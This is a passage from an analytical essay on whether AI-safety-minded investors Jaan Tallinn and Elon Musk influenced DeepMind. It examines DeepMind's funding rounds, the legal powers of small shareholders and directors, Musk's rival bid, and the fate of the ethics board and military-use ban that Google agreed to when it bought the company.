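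Some replies were hopeful. One reader was pleased that someone as rich as Musk was now asking who could prevent unsafe AI instead of whether AI was dangerous. The reader suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write a report comparing its work with DeepMind's, in case Musk read it.

Musk told CNBC and Vanity Fair only that he wanted to see how AI was developing, which doesn't answer the objection about the money. Tallinn's answer was that the company would have found other investors, and Musk could have said the same.

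## Whether DeepMind needed their money

DeepMind could probably have reached its sale to Google without any money from Tallinn or Musk. By the end of 2012 it had raised enough from other investors to cover everything it spent before Google bought it. DeepMind depended much more on its earliest backers, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and the angel investor David Gammon, and there is no sign that either invested out of fear of AI.

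In 2013 DeepMind seems to have had trouble finding investors at the price it wanted. A worried investor's money that year therefore probably added to DeepMind's total funding instead of replacing someone else's, contrary to Tallinn's displacement argument.

### How the founders reached Thiel

In 2010 Hassabis and Suleyman had few people to ask for money. Gammon would invest only if they came to his home and persuaded his wife and three sons, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter that draws on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. The family voted yes. Hassabis found this undignified, but told Mallaby he "couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon".

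Thiel was harder to reach from London. He paid for the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, where Hassabis presented his research plan that August. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute of Thiel's time.

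A Substack post about Mallaby's book, also titled *Book review*, gives Legg more of the credit. In its account, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. Metz and colleagues describe Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, arriving at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse and noticing a chess board.

These accounts are consistent. The organisers had already given Legg a prize for his thesis, and a conference speaker might well meet its main donor at a party. Yudkowsky's part is the least certain, because Hodson does not mention it and the Substack post summarises someone else's book.

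The introduction to Thiel probably helped DeepMind more than any investment from Tallinn or Musk, since it led to £1.4m of the first £2m. Hassabis had planned his approach for a year and might have got his minute with Thiel without Yudkowsky. The conference would have been harder to replace, because it was one of the few places where someone could announce a plan to build AGI to an audience that included a sympathetic billionaire. People who worried about AI therefore probably helped DeepMind more by running the conference than by buying shares in the company.

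### What Founders Fund wanted

Thiel wanted AGI to arrive sooner. In his 2009 talk about the danger of a slow Singularity, he argued that the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He also liked to back ideas that most people thought were wrong, and in 2010 AGI was among the ideas least popular with investors.

The terms of the first round suggest that the founders had little choice. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in June 2026 that Founders Fund got half the company for $2m, at a valuation of $4m. Half may be too high. At the Series A price, £1.4m bought about 2.45 million shares, or roughly 30% of the Series A and founders' shares combined. If the $4m was DeepMind's value before the investment, $2m would have bought a third, which is much closer to the filings. The founders may also have received some of their shares later, in which case the fund's original stake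 was larger than 30%. Even 30% was a lot to give up for £1.4m, but Mallaby writes that "there was no other capital available".

According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The review calls the second reason bizarre for 2012. That reason makes more sense given AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory produced that year, which set off a race to hire AI researchers. The race made the field more fashionable and its researchers more expensive, so Thiel's two complaints may have had the same cause.

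Thiel's partners at Founders Fund did not all agree with him. The firm let individual partners back companies without a vote, because Thiel thought voting produced a portfolio of safe, mediocre start-ups. Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board and travelled to London for its meetings, remained enthusiastic. The other partners asked what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed they did not understand AGI, which he believed would transform every product.

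Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek repeatedly promised to lead the next round, but that in Series C the fund backed out of leading at the last minute and invested a smaller sum. Blockworks describes this as breaking a promise to invest $10m. Mallaby's own statement is more reliable, and it is compatible with the LessWrong review if Thiel personally had given up on DeepMind but Nosek still persuaded the fund to invest some money.

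### When an investor adds money

Whether a worried investor displaces anyone depends on how much the other investors would have paid. Suppose a company wants to raise an amount R, the other investors will provide up to D, and the worried investor offers w. If the company stops selling shares once it reaches R, then:

Money added = min(R, D + w) − min(R, D)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets. The formula compares how much the company raises with and without the worried investor. For example, the round could be £25m and the cheque £3m, which are close to DeepMind's 2013 fundraising and Musk's part in it.

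- If the others would provide £30m, the company raises £25m either way. The worried investor adds nothing and displaces £3m.
- If the others would provide £20m, the company raises £23m with him and £20m without him. He adds the full £3m and displaces nobody.
- If the others would provide £23m, he fills the last £2m of the gap and displaces £1m.

In real funding rounds, investors often wait for somebody else to commit, so a small cheque can occasionally rescue a round many times its size. An investor can also affect the share price. If Musk had not invested, DeepMind might have sold the same shares to somebody else at a slightly lower price, and his investment would then have added only the difference, not the whole $5m.

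### How scarce money was in 2013

Hassabis told Mallaby that in 2013 he was having "inane conversations nonstop with investors" and felt his brain was wasting away. The Substack *Book review* reports that he spent half his time seeking money in California. The dates of DeepMind's share issues, which ran from March to December, also suggest the round was slow to close.

According to Blockworks, the round was nearly complete when Founders Fund broke its promise. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll, which he called "deeply scary". The newsletter does not name the replacement. Musk's $5m would have filled half of a $10m gap. Horizons Ventures could have filled all of it, but its part in the round is unconfirmed.

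This is good evidence that Series C was short of investors, though nearly all of it comes from Hassabis, as reported by Mallaby. Hassabis has a reason to remember the fundraising as unbearable, because that explains why he sold a promising company to Google.

The share price supports a more optimistic view of DeepMind's ability to raise money. Investors in 2013 paid around £6 a share, about 70% more than in Series B, whereas a company desperate for money would normally have to accept a lower price. DeepMind had investors, but perhaps not enough at its asking price, which would fit Thiel's complaint about the expense. Horizons Ventures' willingness to invest also shows that Founders Fund was not the only firm prepared to back a company without a product, though it does not show that Horizons would have bought Tallinn's and Musk's shares as well.

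The size of the shortfall is uncertain too. Blockworks says Hassabis was counting on $65m from Series C. DeepMind's accounts show only about £24.7m of new money in 2013, or $39m, so the round seems to have missed its target by 40%. However, $65m was worth about £41.5m at that year's average exchange rate, and DeepMind had raised £41.4m across all its rounds by the end of 2013. Somebody may have mistaken that total for the target of a single round, in which case there may have been no shortfall.

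The payroll story is harder to believe as told. DeepMind had raised £16.7m by the end of 2012, and its total losses by the end of 2013 were £8.9m. Even if Series C had raised nothing, the first two rounds would have covered those losses and left £7.8m.

DeepMind's losses were close to the cash it had spent. Subtracting the £8.9m of losses from the £41.4m that investors had paid in leaves £32.5m, and DeepMind had £32.0m in the bank. Unless much of its Series B money was unavailable, it was not about to run out of cash in 2013.

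Hassabis may have meant that DeepMind could not pay for all the researchers it planned to hire, and the story may have been exaggerated in retelling. Alternatively, the story may belong to an earlier round. DeepMind had raised only about £2m before Series B and had lost £2.3m by the end of 2012, so without new investment it would have run out of money during 2012. A late withdrawal in the winter of 2011–12 could have threatened the payroll. But Mallaby clearly places the Founders Fund withdrawal in Series C, so this explanation works only if he or Hassabis combined two events.

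An earlier crisis would make Tallinn's money more important, since he joined the board just before DeepMind issued its first Series B shares. But if his fund had bought its whole 1% in that round, it would have paid about £580,000, or 4% of the total, and the rest would have kept DeepMind going for well over a year.

### How many months the money bought

A simple measure of what an investment was worth to a company is how many months of spending it could cover. DeepMind's losses, which were close to its spending, averaged about £90,000 a month from its founding in November 2010 to the end of 2012. In 2013 it lost £6.6m, or £550,000 a month.

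| Investment | Estimated amount | Monthly spending | Months of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund's first investment | £1.4m | £90,000 | About 15 |
| Tallinn's fund, both rounds | £0.6m to £1.1m | £550,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Musk | £3.0m to £3.3m | £550,000 | About 6 |

The range for Tallinn depends on how many of his shares he bought at the higher 2013 price. The 2013 spending rate applies to him even if he bought mostly in Series B, because DeepMind had spent very little of that round's money by the end of 2012.

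Founders Fund's first investment was less than half the size of Musk's, but it lasted more than twice as long because DeepMind was still tiny. It also came when the founders had almost nobody else to ask for money.

Tallinn and Musk gave DeepMind at most seven or eight extra months of funding, and only if nobody would have replaced them. DeepMind was growing quickly, so their money would have covered less time at the spending rate of late 2013. More importantly, Google bought the company before DeepMind needed the extra time. Its £32.0m in the bank would have lasted almost five years at the 2013 rate, and without Tallinn and Musk it would still have had about £28m at the sale. Hodson's remark that DeepMind had "plenty of cash on hand" when it was sold is correct, whatever had happened earlier in the year.

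A start-up with £32m can hire more people than one with £8m, even before it spends the money, because it can be sure of paying them for longer. The 2013 round may therefore have encouraged DeepMind to hire faster, and Tallinn and Musk supplied perhaps a sixth of it. Faster hiring is the most plausible way their money could have made a difference, but the accounts do not show which researchers DeepMind would have gone without.

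### The alternative of an earlier sale

If DeepMind had run short of money, Hassabis would probably have sold the company sooner rather than closed it. Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, and the LessWrong *Book review* says Facebook offered more than Google. Blockworks reports that trouble with the Series C led Hassabis to return to a recent email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive whom Larry Page had asked to assemble AI teams. Extra money from investors would have helped DeepMind stay independent a little longer and bargain from a stronger position.

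Their money could not have paid for what Hassabis wanted next. He told Mallaby that he chose Google for its computers and to escape fundraising. Blockworks puts DeepMind's staff costs after the sale at $260m a year, which matches the £200m Hodson gives for 2017. At that rate, everything Tallinn and Musk had invested would have covered the staff for about a week. The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic later proved that an independent laboratory could raise enough, though with difficulty. But they did so after DeepMind's successes had shown investors what AI could do, so their experience is weak evidence of what Hassabis could have raised in 2013.

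Musk may have affected DeepMind's finances much more by talking about the company than by investing in it. Both reviews say that his boast to Page about his stake drew Google's attention, but he probably bought his shares too late for this to have happened. If he prompted Google to act, he most likely did so in 2012, soon after his lunch with Hassabis, and he could have recommended the company to a friend without owning shares.

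## What influence the investors had, and Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Tallinn and Musk could not direct DeepMind's research or stop Google from buying the company. Tallinn sat on the board, but his fund held only about 1% of the shares. Musk held 3.1% and had no board seat. When Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013, he tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis turned him down.

The investors may have had more influence through their names than through their votes. Suleyman invoked DeepMind's billionaire backers when he pressed Google on safety, although he later admitted that they "didn't really have our backs".

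### The powers of a shareholder

An early shareholder can vote at general meetings, learn about the company's work, try to persuade the founders, and refuse to sell. Some also get a seat on the board. Tallinn had a board seat and Musk did not, but both could do the rest. Most of these options give little influence to someone with as few shares as they had.

Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders decide ordinary matters by a simple majority. Changing a company's articles of association, which govern its shares, meetings and directors, requires a special resolution, passed with at least 75% of the votes. Anyone with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block a change to the articles.

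If each DeepMind share carried one vote, Founders Fund was the only known shareholder that could do this alone. Hassabis and Legg had 25.4% between them, which was barely enough. Musk and Tallinn had about 4%, so they would have needed allies with another 21%.

| Holder | Stake at the sale | Seat on the board | Could block a special resolution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | Luke Nosek, from February 2011 | Yes |
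| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | None | No |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | About 1% | Tallinn, from December 2011 | No |

Even the largest investor did not always get its way. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley because he doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. In a talk reported by Pulse, Hassabis recalled that the founders eventually convinced Thiel there were good reasons to stay in London. Since they won this argument when they had almost nobody else to ask for money, they were unlikely to take orders later from someone with 1% or 3% of the shares.

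An investor doesn't need a large stake to be persuasive, and Musk was good at getting people's attention. But he had met Hassabis and discussed AI with him before he owned any shares in DeepMind.

### Tallinn as a director

Tallinn was a director for 25 months, from December 2011 until the sale. Companies House gives his address as Ambient Sound Investments, and a biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists him as a partner there. So he was almost certainly an investor director, though the register does not record whom he represented.

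A board seat was a lot to give Tallinn, whose fund ended up with 1%. The founders may have wanted his advice, especially as Legg shared his fears, but they did not give up control to get it. Companies House received notice of Tallinn's appointment on 27 January 2012, along with notices that Gammon had left and that Legg and Suleyman had joined. These changes increased the founders' share of the board from one seat out of three to three out of five.

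Directors normally have one vote each, however many shares they own, so Tallinn's vote on the board probably counted as much as Hassabis's. Tallinn and Nosek could not outvote the three founders if they all agreed. After Bart Swanson joined in June 2013, the three directors who were not founders could tie a vote against the founders, which would defeat a proposal unless the chair had a casting vote. To block a proposal in the last seven months before the sale, Tallinn would have needed both Nosek and Swanson, and neither is known to have shared his fear of AI.

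The law also limited how Tallinn could vote as a director. A British director must use independent judgement and try to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. Under the Companies Act, directors must also consider the long term and the company's effect on the community, so Tallinn could properly have argued for caution, but he could not have voted to hold back the research simply because his own fund preferred it.

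Directors also have to keep the company's secrets. As a board member, Tallinn could learn more than he could have in the kitchen, but he was less free to share it with other people who worried about AI.

Neither Tallinn nor the founders have given a clear public account of what he did about safety as a director. His explanations of his investments focus on informal conversation. He may still have achieved something as a director, because board minutes are private and a director can change a plan by asking an awkward question before a vote. But there is no evidence that DeepMind did anything differently because he was on its board.

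Tallinn seems to have still thought board seats were useful when he later invested in Anthropic. He did not join its board, but he told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted to represent his concerns there, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As Anthropic's lead investor, Tallinn had much more bargaining power than he had at DeepMind.

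### Why a small shareholder could not block the sale

Google bought DeepMind by buying its shares, so in principle any shareholder, even one with 1%, could refuse to sell. But British law and many companies' articles of association prevent a small shareholder from blocking a sale that nearly everyone else wants. A buyer has three main ways to deal with a shareholder who refuses.

- **A drag-along clause.** A company's articles can oblige minority shareholders to sell on the same terms once an agreed majority has accepted an offer. If the articles have no such clause, shareholders with 75% of the votes can add one, though a court may strike down a change made in bad faith.
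- **A squeeze-out.** Someone who bids for a whole company and gets 90% of the shares can compel the remaining holders to sell. Google could have reached about 96% without Musk and Tallinn.
- **A scheme of arrangement.** A court can make a sale binding on everyone if most of the shareholders who vote are in favour and they own at least 75% of the voting shares by value.

Musk might have had a little more power than his 3.1% stake alone would have given him, because the 90% test applies separately to each class of share. Series C contained at most about 4.17 million shares. If Musk bought all 505,051 of his shares in that round, he owned at least 12% of the class and could have prevented a squeeze-out of its holders. He still could not have blocked a scheme of arrangement alone, because that would have taken more than 25% of the votes in the class.

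It is unconfirmed whether DeepMind's articles had a drag-along clause. Such clauses are common in Britain, and the British venture capital industry's model articles for start-ups, BVCA's *Articles of Association*, include one. DeepMind had professional investors from 2011 and probably adopted something similar, but companies can change the model, including the size of the majority that can force a sale.

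DeepMind changed its articles of association around the time of the sale. Companies House received resolutions about the articles on 16 December 2013 and on 23, 27 and 31 January 2014, and a notice on 19 December that the rights attached to some shares had changed. If DeepMind met the 15-day deadline for filing special resolutions, its shareholders passed the first one in December. That resolution could have been preparation for the sale or paperwork for the shares DeepMind had issued on 2 December. The resolution filed on 23 January, the day before the directors resigned, is more likely to have been about the sale to Google.

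Founders Fund was in a much stronger position because its 27.4% stake could have stopped a squeeze-out, a change to the articles or, probably, a scheme of arrangement. Only an existing drag-along clause with a low enough threshold could have forced it to sell. It is the only outside investor known to have had a real chance of blocking Google, but it was a venture capital firm with clients to repay, and it sold its shares.

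Musk sold too. DeepMind recorded the transfer of all his trust's shares in its 2014 annual return, under the date 17 March. The delay of almost two months probably doesn't mean he resisted, because a British company cannot normally register a transfer until the buyer has dealt with the stamp duty. If he had kept his shares, he would have been a tiny shareholder in a company Google controlled.

### Musk's rival offer

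Readly's *The control key* (2023), which reproduces part of Isaacson's account, describes Musk as dismayed to hear that Page and Google planned to buy DeepMind. Musk and Nosek, an old friend from PayPal, tried to raise enough money to buy it first. Isaacson writes that during a party in Los Angeles, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis. According to Fortune (2023), which also relies on Isaacson, Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

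Nosek was in an awkward position because, as a DeepMind director, he had to consider the interests of all its shareholders while also helping one of them to buy the company. Founders Fund had just backed out of leading DeepMind's Series C, and there is no sign that Thiel or the other partners supported a much larger commitment a few months later.

The terms of Musk's offer are uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) says that he proposed bringing DeepMind into Tesla or SpaceX. View from the Wing, a travel blog, puts the offer at up to 5% of Tesla. Neither is a strong source for a private negotiation, and they may be describing different stages of it.

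If the blog's figures were right, DeepMind's founders would have turned down two bids higher than the $650m that Google paid. Tesla was worth roughly $18bn at the end of 2013, so 5% of it came to about $900m, and the blog says Facebook offered $800m. But Tesla's directors would have had to approve such a payment, and its share price could have fallen before anyone was able to sell.

A cash purchase may have been less difficult than it sounds. At Google's price, the whole company would have cost $650m, but Musk already owned 3.1% of it. If Founders Fund had kept its shares, he would have needed about $450m. If the founders had also kept theirs, buying the remaining shares would have cost about $250m. Musk was a billionaire several times over, although most of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares.

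Paying for the research afterwards was the bigger problem. DeepMind's staff alone later cost about $260m a year, nearly a third of the roughly $850m in cash that Tesla had at the end of 2013. Tesla lost $74m that year, while Google ended it with almost $59bn in cash and securities.

This fits the reason most accounts give for Hassabis's refusal. 24/7 Wall St. attributes it to resources and to how well each buyer suited DeepMind's mission, and says Musk could not guarantee the same computing power. The LessWrong *Book review* also argues that Google's promise of computing power decided the matter, and that it looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel. The reviewer adds that Mallaby says little about why DeepMind rejected the bid and that other sources disagree about which buyer offered it more independence. Hassabis was also tired of raising money, and Musk and Nosek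 were still trying to raise it when they called him.

The refusal ended any influence Musk had through friendship. He had recognised Hassabis's ability early, but the *Book review* says Musk turned against him in 2014. He later called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. In a passage the review quotes, Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year after the bid and wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself.

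Mallaby's reading of Musk's motive is harsh, and may have been influenced by the many hours he spent with Hassabis, who was by then Musk's rival. But the terms of the offer support part of it. Musk warned Hassabis against corporate control of AGI, then proposed putting DeepMind inside a corporation he himself controlled. His objection makes more sense if he was worried about Page in particular.

### When Musk quarrelled with Page

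Musk and Page were close friends who disagreed about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why anyone should mind if machines became more intelligent than humans, or even conscious, since this would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental because a machine's consciousness could be just as valuable. He accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased towards his own species, and Musk agreed that he was on the side of humans.

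Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues place what appears to be the same argument at his 44th birthday party, in 2015.

If Isaacson is right, Musk knew before Google's bid that Larry Page, the head of Google, did not mind if machines replaced humanity. That would have given Musk a specific reason to keep DeepMind from Page, and it would be enough to explain his remark about Larry on the Skype call. If the party was in 2015, the quarrel happened about 18 months after the sale and cannot have caused the rival offer, but it would help explain why Musk co-founded OpenAI later that year.

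Several sources give the earlier date, but they are not independent. Fortune and Business Insider retell Isaacson's book, and Readly reproduces it. Musk's complaint against OpenAI also gives 2013, but other parts of it draw on Isaacson. Fortune adds that Musk approached Hassabis "shortly after" the party, which is doubtful because Musk's birthday is in June and he did not hear of Google's plan until the end of the year.

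Metz and colleagues drew on many interviews and tied the party to a particular birthday, so their date deserves at least as much weight. Both accounts could be partly right. The two men often talked about AI and may have had much the same argument at more than one party. People retelling the story later may then have placed the most memorable lines at whichever party they were describing.

The Skype call is some evidence that Musk already distrusted Page's views in 2013. He said that AI should not be controlled by Larry, naming Page rather than Google. But that quotation also comes from Isaacson, who interviewed Musk years after Musk and Page had fallen out. Musk's opposition to the sale is well established, but the claim that he opposed it because of the birthday quarrel depends on a disputed date.

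### Suleyman's billionaire backers

Suleyman used the investors' reputation without needing them to act. According to the *Book review*, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He invoked the company's billionaire backers as though they would support its demands, but later conceded that they "didn't really have our backs".

Suleyman's admission is believable partly because it does him no credit. It also fits what the backers did: Thiel's firm withdrew from leading the last round, Musk tried to buy the company for himself, and both sold their shares to Google. The remark does not show whether Suleyman was bluffing or believed his argument at the time and only later realised how little support he had.

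Such a threat can work even when it is empty, because the other side has to guess whether it is real. Suppose Google thought there was a 10% chance that angry backers would wreck the purchase, and that losing DeepMind would cost it $300m. It would then make sense for Google to accept any condition that cost less than $30m. That would include a committee that meets occasionally, but the same threat would not have persuaded Google to give up control of a technology that might be worth billions.

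The backers' reputation was therefore most useful for winning promises that were easy to make. It also mattered most before the sale, when they still owned shares and could at least delay it. Afterwards they had no votes, directors or shares, and could only criticise Google in public or fund a competitor.

Musk's known fear of AI could have made Suleyman's warning more convincing. Musk did not begin to warn the public about AI until 2014, but Page knew him well and would have heard his views in private. A worried investor, even one with few shares, gave the founders a more credible threat than a backer who cared only about profit, whom everyone would have expected to take the money.

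It is much harder to show that Google agreed to anything because of the backers. The founders had a stronger threat than the backers did, because Google wanted DeepMind mainly for its researchers, who could refuse to join or later quit. The founders also had a higher offer from Facebook. Google might well have accepted the same safety terms even if Suleyman had never mentioned a billionaire's backing.

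## The ethics board condition and what became of it

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board of founders and outsiders, meant to limit Google's control over what DeepMind built. DeepMind's founders negotiated both safety terms, and no published account credits an investor with asking for either.

The ethics board seems to have met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015, and it reached no conclusions. The military ban lasted longer, but in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which Google DeepMind builds, on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

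### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the terms, so their exact wording is unknown. The evidence for them comes from journalists' unnamed sources and remarks participants made years later.

On 26 January 2014, two people familiar with the deal told The Information, a technology news site, that Google had agreed to an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. DeepMind had "pushed for" the board, which would "devise rules for how Google can and can't use the technology", according to a sentence from the paywalled report that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion *has someone had a polite word with them*.

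Other outlets added little. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, a blog post based on an Ars Technica article, repeated that the board would decide how Google could use AI research. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said that nobody outside the deal knew who would sit on the board, how it would work or when Google would have to consult it.

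The military ban seems to have stayed private at first. That February, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) listed some of the rumours about the purchase in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military, and people were asking whether Google was building a robot army. A public promise to keep DeepMind's work away from the military would have partly answered that question.

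The best evidence for the ban comes from Hassabis, who said the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Hassabis negotiated the sale, so he knew what the agreement contained, but he may have been summarising a clause that had exceptions or an end date. Metz and colleagues also report the ban, along with a condition that independent technologists and ethicists oversee DeepMind's AGI.

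Hodson's 2019 article has the most specific claims about the ethics board. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. The contract gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The source said this was far more than a cosmetic concession. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract.

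| Reported term | Who reported it | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Google will set up an ethics board to prevent abuse | The Information, January 2014 | Two unnamed people familiar with the deal |
| No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Hassabis, quoted by Turner in 2026 | He negotiated the sale |
| The ethics board controls any AGI that DeepMind creates | Hodson, 2019 | One unnamed person familiar with the transaction |
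| All three founders sit on the ethics board | Hodson, 2019 | Another unnamed source, close to both companies |

These reports differ about how much the ethics board could decide. Rules for Google's use of "the technology" would have covered DeepMind's existing programs from the first day, whereas control over AGI would have had no effect until someone built it. Suleyman supported the narrower version in 2017. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that he told Wired UK the board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. If he and Hodson's source were right, the board had no say over most of what Google was likely to sell in the following decade.

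### Who obtained the terms

In his history, Mallaby credits Suleyman and Hassabis with the safety terms, and the other evidence supports this. The Information reported that DeepMind had pushed for the ethics board, and Metz and colleagues write that the founders insisted on both conditions. Suleyman did invoke the company's rich backers when he pressed Google, but this does not mean the backers had asked for anything.

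Tallinn was the investor most likely to have had a part in creating the ethics board. He was a DeepMind director until the sale and had feared AI for years. Yet he told The Guardian in January 2017, for *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations". He said that, to the best of his knowledge, DeepMind had turned down more money elsewhere partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn approved of the board, so he had no reason to hide any part in creating it. He may have encouraged the founders in earlier conversations, though Legg needed no persuading that AGI was dangerous.

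Musk is an even less likely source of the terms, because he was trying to prevent the sale.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what DeepMind's "push" for an ethics board revealed about Google. One thought it meant Google was not taking the danger seriously. Another replied that DeepMind had simply been the one to propose the board, and that Google's willingness to accept it might be a good sign. The comparison with Facebook favours the second view. Facebook reportedly took little interest in the subject, and Metz and colleagues write that Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but would not agree to their conditions.

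The founders may therefore have paid for the terms, but it is hard to calculate how much. If Facebook offered $800m for the shares, as View from the Wing reports, choosing Google's $650m cost the shareholders $150m, including about $46m for the founders, $41m for Founders Fund, $4.7m for Musk and $1.5m for Tallinn. The investors would then have contributed to the ethics board by accepting a lower price. But the source is weak, and if Facebook's extra money was a bonus for the founders, only the founders gave anything up. They also wanted Google's computers, so any money they gave up was not only for safety.

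### The meeting at SpaceX

Hassabis was still setting up the ethics board in late 2014, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a profile in MIT Technology Review. The board did not meet until August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale.

Musk hosted the meeting at SpaceX. He no longer owned DeepMind shares, so he was there because of his fame and his interest in the subject. If Metz and colleagues have the right date for the birthday party, he had quarrelled with Page about AI weeks before.

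In their account of the meeting, Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that the public would turn on Google as AI spread false information and took jobs, and argued that Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed with him. Page thought the worries were overblown and expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

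The ethics board reached no conclusions at the meeting, and Metz and colleagues report that it never met again. A few months later, Musk, whom Google had invited to discuss DeepMind's work in confidence, helped found a competitor, OpenAI.

An inconclusive first meeting would not have mattered much if others had followed, since large companies often use a first meeting to introduce the members and find out where they disagree. But the agenda already differed from the board's reported purpose. Who should control AGI and how Google should compensate people who lose their jobs are separate questions, and a board could settle either one without making progress on the other.

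### Years of secrecy

DeepMind kept talking about the ethics board as though it were active. At a press conference in January 2016, The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would publish any information about it. He said the company had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He added that it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters, that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing important enough to announce had happened.

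Some of this was true, since the board had met five months earlier and had produced nothing to announce. But "progressing very well" is hard to reconcile with a single meeting that ended in disagreement, unless Hassabis meant private work on choosing new members.

A year later a DeepMind spokesperson gave The Guardian much the same explanation. The company wanted independent experts from outside AI, and it took time to bring them up to speed. Three years after the sale, DeepMind was apparently still teaching the board's members about AI, and it still refused to name them or describe what they discussed.

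The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of AI widely known, defended the delay. He told The Guardian that the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, so doing it well was probably more important than doing it quickly. He could not think of another case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to control how the buyer used the group's inventions.

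Bostrom's defence depends on the board being ready before anyone needs it. That requires somebody to decide when a system is close enough to AGI for the board to take charge. AI systems become more capable gradually, and people disagree about which abilities count as AGI. If Google or DeepMind made this decision, either could delay the board indefinitely by denying that it had built AGI.

In 2016 DeepMind set up a more open panel of independent reviewers for its health projects with British hospitals. It published their names, and Suleyman promised that they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it did not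 recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its freedom to speak openly made its oversight more radical than Bracken had expected.

In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google's products, and many people thought the transfer broke this promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. The panel could criticise what the company did with its data but had no power over who owned the division, and reviewers of DeepMind's other research would have lacked the same power.

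### Talks about a new board

DeepMind's founders spent several years trying to get a stronger arrangement. Mallaby describes negotiations between 2016 and 2019 over a nine-member board with three seats each for DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet, and independent members.

If each member had one vote, five votes would make a majority. DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed two of the three independents to win a disputed vote. If every independent was equally likely to support either side, each side would win half the time. If one independent always voted with Alphabet, Alphabet would need only one of the other two and would win three times out of four. With two reliable supporters, it would win every time. The plan's value to DeepMind therefore depended on who chose the independents, who could dismiss them and whether they hoped for Google's money or goodwill.

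DeepMind's founders also proposed giving the company the legal structure of a non-profit, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google replied that the proposal made no sense given how much money it had put into the company. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over.

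Olson reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a Google body made up mostly of senior executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Her report did not cover what had happened to the original ethics board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy". DeepMind may have had that autonomy over its research agenda, but Google had kept the final decision on the question the founders had been negotiating about.

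Google had tried an outside board of its own in the meantime. In spring 2019 it announced an eight-member council, separate from the DeepMind ethics board, to advise on all its AI work. The council was to meet four times that year, but critics objected to several of the members, and Google cancelled it after little more than a week (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Publishing the names let outsiders judge the members, but it also gave Google a reason to prefer internal committees, whose members attract less attention.

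### The end of the military ban

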